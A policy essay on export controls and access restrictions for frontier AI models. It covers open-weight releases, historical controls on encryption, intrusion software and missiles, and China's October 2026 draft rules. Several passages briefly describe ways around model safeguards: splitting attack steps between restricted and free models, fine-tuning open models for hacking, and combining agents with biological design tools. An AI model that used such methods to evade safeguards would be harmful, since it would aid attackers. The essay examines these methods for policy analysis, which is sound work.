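Safeguards on open models add little. SecureBio found that none of the open models it tested refused even half of its dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though its test did not check whether the answers were correct. Once an open model has the relevant knowledge, an attacker can use it instead of a better-protected model.

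A restriction on hosted models is therefore a weak defence in biology if nothing else changes. It makes more sense as a way to delay access to the most dangerous capabilities while governments finish the quick measures and pay for the slow ones. It would also help more if the companies that publish open models held back the same capabilities.

### Weaker models as a safety valve and a loophole

Leaving weaker models unrestricted makes a narrow restriction easier to justify. A student or small hospital that can't get Mythos can still download something useful, and officials have fewer people to vet. Open models can also do work that stronger models' safeguards block. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

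The same freedom can defeat the restriction, because people can combine free tools into something that may be more dangerous than any one of them. For example, a general AI agent can help a novice run a biological design tool, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that the agent doesn't have to advance biology itself. A regulator who tested the agent and the tool separately might pass both.

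An attacker could also split the work between models, sending only the hard steps that look harmless to the restricted model and the openly malicious steps to a free one. The restricted model's seller would see a few ordinary engineering questions.

Further training is another way around the restriction. An open model that falls just short of a threshold may cross it after someone trains it on more hacking problems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are already tuning their open models for cyber tasks while some American companies slow their releases. Each of these open models also raises the baseline regulators may use to judge the next one.

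Testers who try likely modifications before an open release therefore need to include combinations with other free tools. Even then, a model that passes today may fail when somebody publishes a better tool.

### Did the June controls send customers to China?

The displacement argument is that restricting American models moves use of a capability to suppliers with fewer safeguards rather than reducing it. The events of June 2026 appear at first to support this. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and four days later Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which nobody could switch off once customers had downloaded it. Z.ai had already used the American restriction as a selling point, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026).

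Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley responded with praise. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs.

GLM-5.2 did less well in independent tests. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, Opus 4.8 at 38% and Mythos Preview at 57%. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.2 longer tasks and reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it often made a good start but completed none of the long attack scenarios. Finding a bug is easier than exploiting one, so GLM-5.2 may have been close to Mythos at finding bugs, but it was far behind at exploiting them, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

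GLM-5.3's reported lead over Fable 5 also calls for caution. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 outscored Fable 5 with 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. But the public version of Fable hands many cyber requests to a weaker model. If Z.ai tested that version, the comparison partly reflects Fable's safeguards. Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months is a better guide to the gap.

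There is good evidence that Americans use Chinese open models heavily. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) that these models have accounted for as much as 46% of the text that American users process with AI, and that 80% of the start-ups pitching open-source AI products to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had built on them. However, the 46% figure is a peak, and measuring text volume gives extra weight to cheap models that people run in bulk. The 80% figure covers only start-ups that had already chosen open models.

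Neither figure shows that the June controls caused any of this use. Showing that would require tracking Fable's customers before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July. Many of them probably moved to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were still on sale and which CAISI rated above GLM-5.2 at hacking. Price is a simpler explanation for GLM-5.2's popularity. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals. Z.ai must also have trained the model before Lutnick sent his letter.

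The controls may have had a slower effect on governments. "Sovereign AI" projects aim to give a country its own models and data centres so that a foreign supplier can't cut it off, and the June shutdown cut off every foreign customer in one evening. But India had already approved its national AI programme in 2024, and the European Union had announced a fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. The shutdown strengthened the argument for such projects, but it is too early to tell whether it also increased their funding.

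How well a restriction prevents misuse depends on whether attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, not on how many customers switch. Even if a million honest customers move to a Chinese model, the restriction can still delay an attacker as long as that model is worse at the dangerous task. The restriction can also fail completely before any customers leave, if one attacker finds a free model that is just as capable.

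### The dispute over open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised President Biden on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was reasonable when the best models had shown little measurable uplift, but the evidence on hacking has changed a great deal since.

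By July 2026 the White House was considering limits on Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, according to Huxiu. American companies objected in two letters. In the first, which the Little Tech Association organised on 22 July, 179 start-ups warned that a ban would shut down products built on Chinese models and put many start-ups out of business.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the second letter two days later. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) describes it as a response to the growing debate over regulation. Xinhua counted 32 signatories that day (*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). OpenAI also signed (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs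 letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*), but Anthropic had not as of 3 August, according to Huxiu.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can take back a published model or easily trace altered copies. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted laws against its unlawful uses. Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* that they also warn restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems.

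The signatories' point about single points of failure is strong, and the June shutdown is the obvious example. Their point about defenders is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities, because trusted access can give defenders a strong model without giving it to everyone. The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many of the other signatories build on or host those models. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since free models compete with the ones it sells.

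No ban had followed by mid-October. Zhou reports that the government had not responded to the distillation claims by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. Zhou expects a mix of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

The Entity List would be a poor tool for this purpose because it restricts what Americans may send to a listed company but does not stop them or anyone else from downloading what the company publishes. Commerce put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and 17 months later Z.ai published the strongest open-weight model in the world.

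Khawam is right that controls have to act at chokepoints, and the ways a capability spreads suggest where those are. A government can limit the chips available for training, require better protection for unpublished weights, and help developers block distillation. The last chance to control the capability comes when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

Even Chinese developers may be willing to wait at that point. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities, and at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. No American law required the delay. It probably lasted no more than about two months, since Epoch classified GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October. In the hospital example, two more months would be enough to finish the repairs.

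### The best case for denying access

Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts most of their premises, agreeing that AI may make terrible attacks much easier, that some people will try them, and that society is not ready to stop them reliably.

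Restrictions can be worthwhile even if they only delay access. Suppose free access to some capability adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Each year of delay then saves 1,000 lives on average, and six months saves 500. Restricting the next dangerous capability can bring the same benefit again. A government can also lift a restriction it has kept too long, but it can't take back weights once they are published.

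Also, only a few companies publish models close to the frontier. If those companies agreed to withhold one narrow capability, or their governments made them, most attackers would have to wait until training became cheap enough for somebody else. That could take much longer than the present lag, because those companies currently publish nearly everything.

Critics reply that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because they relied on a physical bottleneck. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. A new AI capability has a similar bottleneck because it needs a giant data centre, but the bottleneck disappears as costs fall. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody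 can detect misuse or enforce safeguards when a model runs on local hardware, so a system based on nuclear inspections is no longer sufficient.

Others would focus on defence. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, predicts that this will resemble fraud prevention, with companies constantly hardening and monitoring their systems. It warns that too much emphasis on denying access could weaken American security. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

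These replies are convincing against a permanent ban, which would eventually mean policing gaming computers, but much weaker against a delay of a few months or years, which Toner herself supports. Papadatos's objection is also a reason for delay, since hospitals are among the organisations that most need the time. But Toner admits that the time may be too short if several threats arrive together, or if somebody finds a way to make existing public models much better at hacking, which restrictions on new models would not help with.

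## What did controls on encryption, hacking tools and missiles achieve, and can states coordinate on AI?

Governments have tried to slow the spread of dangerous technology before, and their controls on encryption, hacking software and missiles are old enough to judge. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program, a hacking tool or a file of model weights can make another for free. Missiles are much harder to copy, and this difference explains much of how the controls turned out.

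### Encryption and the 40-bit browser

Until late 1996, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The main limit was on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, officials quickly approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits.

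Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine would have needed about three seconds to find a 40-bit key, because there are 65,536 times fewer of them to try.

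A limit on key length was easy to administer because a company could check its own product in a minute. But a fixed limit left foreign users with less protection every year. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a key effectively loses one bit of strength in that time.

Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that American companies could not export. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Phil Zimmermann's American program PGP also reached foreign computers soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers.

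President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a feature that let the authorities recover keys. Few customers wanted products with that feature. In January 2000, after years of lobbying and court challenges such as Daniel Bernstein's, the department let companies export retail products of any key length to nearly every country after a single technical review.

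Matthew Eitel of CEPA quotes the judgment that the policy "left innocent Internet users abroad less secure" and hurt American companies, with little evidence that it met its goals. This is fair about the costs but probably understates the benefits to intelligence agencies. They wanted to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable, and most people never replace the encryption that comes with their browser, so the rule may well have kept that traffic readable for several extra years. It could not stop people who had a reason to look for better encryption, including any competent spy or criminal.

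The weakened products also did harm long after the rules changed. Many websites kept supporting export-grade encryption so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker between a browser and a website switch both to an export-grade key. More than a third of websites with valid security certificates still accepted such keys, and breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing. Researchers found two related flaws, Logjam and DROWN, over the following year. American users were exposed too, because the same servers handled everyone's traffic.

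An AI rule could repeat this mistake by limiting foreign hospitals to a model that finds fewer software flaws. Americans often use the same software, so they too would be left with the flaws that nobody had found.

### The rule that caught the researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states with common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

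Intrusion software had no obvious numerical threshold to control, so the lists defined it by what it does. To meet the definition, software must avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either take or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program follows outside instructions. The lists controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

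Nearly every exploit alters the path of a program, including the harmless demonstrations that researchers send software companies to prove that a flaw is real. Sending one to a company in another country might need a licence. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of May 2015 made the problem worse, because it would have refused licences by default for products that supported unknown exploits. The department received more than 250 comments on the proposal, most of them hostile. The same year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the controls, although the contest's purpose was to get flaws reported and fixed.

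The department dropped its proposal, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. The American rule took effect in March 2022, with a licence exception that lets most security work continue. It still requires a licence for many sales to governments that the United States considers a concern.

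The United States therefore took more than eight years to turn an agreed entry into a working rule. If AI cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, they would double about 21 times in that period.

The control helped governments act against some spyware makers. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export permission in 2016, after leaked files had revealed the company's customers. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence, a case they could not have brought without the control. But the control did little when the seller's government approved of the sale. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it largely copies the lists, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group. The United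 States eventually put NSO on its Entity List instead.

A rule on AI systems that find software flaws would have the same wording problem. Wassenaar's members solved much of it by adding an exception for defensive purposes. They could have saved four years by consulting security researchers before they adopted the text.

### Three hundred kilometres and 500 kilograms

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members have agreed to refuse nearly all sales of them. A simple early nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is enough to reach important targets in a small region. An exporter can't avoid this rule by fitting a heavy warhead that shortens the range, because officials consider how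 far the missile could fly with a lighter one.

When a member refuses a sale, it also sends the others a denial notice, and they consult that member before approving essentially the same sale. If a buyer tries seven suppliers, each with an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 79%. If the other six follow the first supplier's refusal, the chance falls to 20%. AI developers have no equivalent system, so a customer rejected by one company can apply to the next.

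North Korea stayed outside the regime and became the main alternative supplier, selling missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan, Syria and others. China, also outside it, sold M-11 missiles to Pakistan in the early 1990s. The M-11's advertised range was just under the regime's limit, but it could fly further with a lighter warhead.

In *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry compared individual missile programmes and found that the Missile Technology Control Regime, combined with American pressure, helped to end or limit several of them, including Argentina's Condor and South Africa's programme. It delayed others, such as India's, and did not stop North Korea's or Iran's. The successes are hard to credit to export controls alone, because Argentina's civilian government was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, while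 South Africa was giving up its nuclear weapons and had less use for a missile to carry them. Still, controls that made a programme more expensive probably made it easier to abandon.

Export controls delayed India's development of cryogenic rocket engines, which burn super-cold fuel, by about two decades. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia backed out of teaching India to build the engines and sold it finished ones instead. India did not successfully fly its own until January 2014. The delay mainly affected India's civilian space programme, because cryogenic engines suit satellite launches but work poorly in missiles, as their fuel takes a long time to load.

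The regime's thresholds are also out of date. They put large, slow surveillance drones in the same category as ballistic missiles, so the United States refused some sales to friendly governments, which then bought armed drones from China. Members could not agree on a change, and in 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would apply the regime's looser rules to drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, with or without the other members' agreement.

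### Which of these does AI resemble?

| | Encryption | Intrusion software | Large missiles | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | None | None | Engines, guidance, factories, test sites | Data centres for training, and far less for running a finished model |
| Suppliers | Hundreds of products by 1999 | Many companies | A few states | A few developers, mostly American or Chinese |
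| Copying | Almost free | Almost free | Years of industrial work | Almost free once someone has the weights |
| Parameter | Key length | A description of what it does | Range and payload | None that states have agreed |
| Main reason for change | Foreign competition and faster computers | Harm to defenders | Drones | Not yet applicable |

Controlling a frontier model is like controlling a missile while its developer is training it, and like controlling an encryption program once the weights are public. Coordination should be easier than it was for encryption because so few organisations can train a frontier model. Two governments have authority over most of the companies near the frontier.

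That advantage can disappear quickly. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) ranks it third on a general index of models, behind two versions of Claude. Its hacking results were weaker, so a high general ranking doesn't settle whether a model has a particular dangerous capability.

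AI still lacks a parameter as good as range and payload, which are tied directly to what a missile can destroy. Like key length, training compute is exact but goes out of date as technology changes. A description such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws" is more like the 2013 Wassenaar definition. In his CEPA essay, James Lewis treats the lack of a good parameter as a reason to put off an agreement. Cremean draws a more useful conclusion for national law, that any future control on AI software should be narrow. She notes that the few existing American controls cover only specialised, closed models. The precedents suggest two further safeguards, an exception for defensive work from the start and a fixed date for reviewing the threshold.

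### What Wassenaar and the Australia Group could add

Catch-all controls on sales to weapons programmes already cover AI models. Brockmann of SIPRI writes that, for other uses, some governments apply terms such as "specially designed" more strictly than others. He suggests that states publish guidance on how they apply such terms, and that Wassenaar or the European Union add control-list entries with technical parameters for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition. An entry for unpublished models that can take over industrial control systems would follow the same pattern.

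States would find it difficult to agree on AI controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because every member must consent to a change and Russia is a member. Russia has used its veto to hold up new entries since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members proposing to control a dangerous AI capability would also have to explain the danger to Russia, even though many of them want to keep the capability from it.

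Other members can get around the veto by adopting similar national controls, as the United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries did in 2024 for quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. They could do the same for AI. A smaller group can act faster, but its controls cover fewer countries, and companies have to follow several sets of rules that may differ in detail. Neither these controls nor Wassenaar's would bind China, which is not a member, and both would normally exclude published model weights.

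The Australia Group is a better prospect for biology. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. It also decides by consensus, but neither Russia nor China is a member. The group keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and equipment, and its members tell each other when they deny an export, much as the missile regime's members do.

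The Australia Group took a small step towards controlling design software in 2021, when its members agreed to cover software for certain DNA-assembly machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. They could add unpublished biological design tools that predict or increase a virus's ability to spread, provided that someone can define a test for that capability. The entry would have to be narrow, because a rule covering every protein model would restrict far too much. Lewis recalls a similar problem in early efforts to control biological weapons, which considered restricting breweries because weapons makers can use the same equipment.

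Such an entry could discourage members from licensing a private company's tool to a suspicious buyer. The group could also give members a common list of dangerous capabilities to test for before they allow an open release, even if export law did not cover that release.

### China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry considers the revision routine and not directed at any country.

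The most detailed account of the thresholds comes from 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine. A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The Biden administration also chose the first figure for its abandoned weights rule. Governments that distrust each other have thus arrived at the same number, though perhaps only because it was convenient. The parameter count is a weak guide, since a smaller model can be better. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below that line, but 荣 places it in the top ten. Ranking is a relative threshold, so it always covers exactly ten models, however dangerous or harmless, and releases a model from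 control as soon as ten better ones exist.

The draft also has entries based on what a system does. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Agents would need a licence if, among other tests, they could coordinate at least 60 other agents or use at least 200 outside tools at stated levels of accuracy. These entries are more closely tied to mass-casualty potential than the general thresholds are. But the entry on finding flaws covers the same activity as Wassenaar's 2013 text, and Chinese security researchers will need a similar exception to warn foreign software makers.

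Foreigners could still use any of these models online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover deploying restricted models overseas but exclude websites, apps and programming interfaces. The exclusion seems deliberate, since Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. Lutnick's June letter, by contrast, cut off foreigners' online access to a model that never left its server.

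The exemption makes sense if the main aim is to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control. 荣 links the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would cover such transfers of ownership and foreign licences. It would do little to stop a terrorist with an ordinary account, because that would depend on the seller's own checks.

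The draft also does not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. 荣 explains that it would therefore not apply to Kimi K3 or the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although both have more than 2 trillion parameters. It would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu kept that model closed. Like the American framework of August, the draft puts the strictest limits on closed models, which are the easiest to supervise. The draft gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect.

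New open releases may get more scrutiny, because the ministry promised them simplified licensing rather than a complete exemption. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. If Beijing requires developers to register before they upload new weights, officials have a last chance to stop a dangerous release. American law has no equivalent step. But officials would learn from registration only who is exporting what, and would still have to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

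Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters of the listed technologies must register transfers until the final list takes effect.

### Do Washington and Beijing want the same thing?

Both governments say they want to prevent misuse. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that China's commerce ministry gave "preventing misuse and abuse" as one aim of the draft. Xi Jinping had told President Trump in September that their countries could do this jointly, according to the Chinese account of their talks cited by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. The two sides then set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

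The results so far are modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text calls the dialogue one on "Super Intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. The difference in names is trivial, but neither text commits anyone to withhold a capability.

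Lewis says an agreement requires a small number of parties who see the same danger and agree that it needs action. He wrote before the September summit and judged China and Russia unwilling to hold serious talks. The new dialogue weakens that part of his case. He also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States. He says that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

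A limit on open releases would have the opposite bias, because it would hurt China more. Chatham House says cheap, downloadable models support China's AI diplomacy, and the strongest American models are already closed. Beijing would see a proposal that restrained only Chinese developers as trade policy, with some justification, so Washington would have to offer something in return. It could offer equally strict checks on customers who use hosted American models, for example, or early warnings about flaws in software that both countries use.

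The shared interest is strongest in biology. A pandemic would reach both countries whoever started it, and neither gains if a terrorist group can make a virus. In 2004, China, Russia and the United States all voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and related technology, from non-state groups. The resolution defines related technology partly by national control lists, so if governments listed a biological AI tool, the duty would arguably extend to it without a new treaty.

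Cyber capabilities are a harder case because both governments hack each other, and investigators have linked some seemingly criminal attacks to states. Each government may want to keep AI hacking tools from gangs but supply them to its own contractors, and a rule that separates the two would be hard to write. The governments might more easily agree that every developer should prohibit functions for attacking particular targets, such as hospitals and power systems.

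An AI agreement would be easier to verify than Lewis suggests, at least for publicly available models. Arms inspectors need permission to enter a foreign factory, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. CAISI and AISI did this with Kimi K3, and Chinese testers can open accounts with many American services. Testers cannot examine models that either military keeps for itself, so an agreement would have to exclude them. They would also find a dangerous open-weight model only after its release, unless the developer gave them access earlier.

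A treaty looks premature while nobody can state the threshold it would enforce. Even without a treaty, both countries could require developers to test for the same few biological capabilities before publishing weights. Officials could compare the tests in the new dialogue and use the incident channel to warn each other when a safeguard fails. Z.ai has already temporarily withheld one model's weights without any agreement, which suggests that Chinese developers can accept a short delay.
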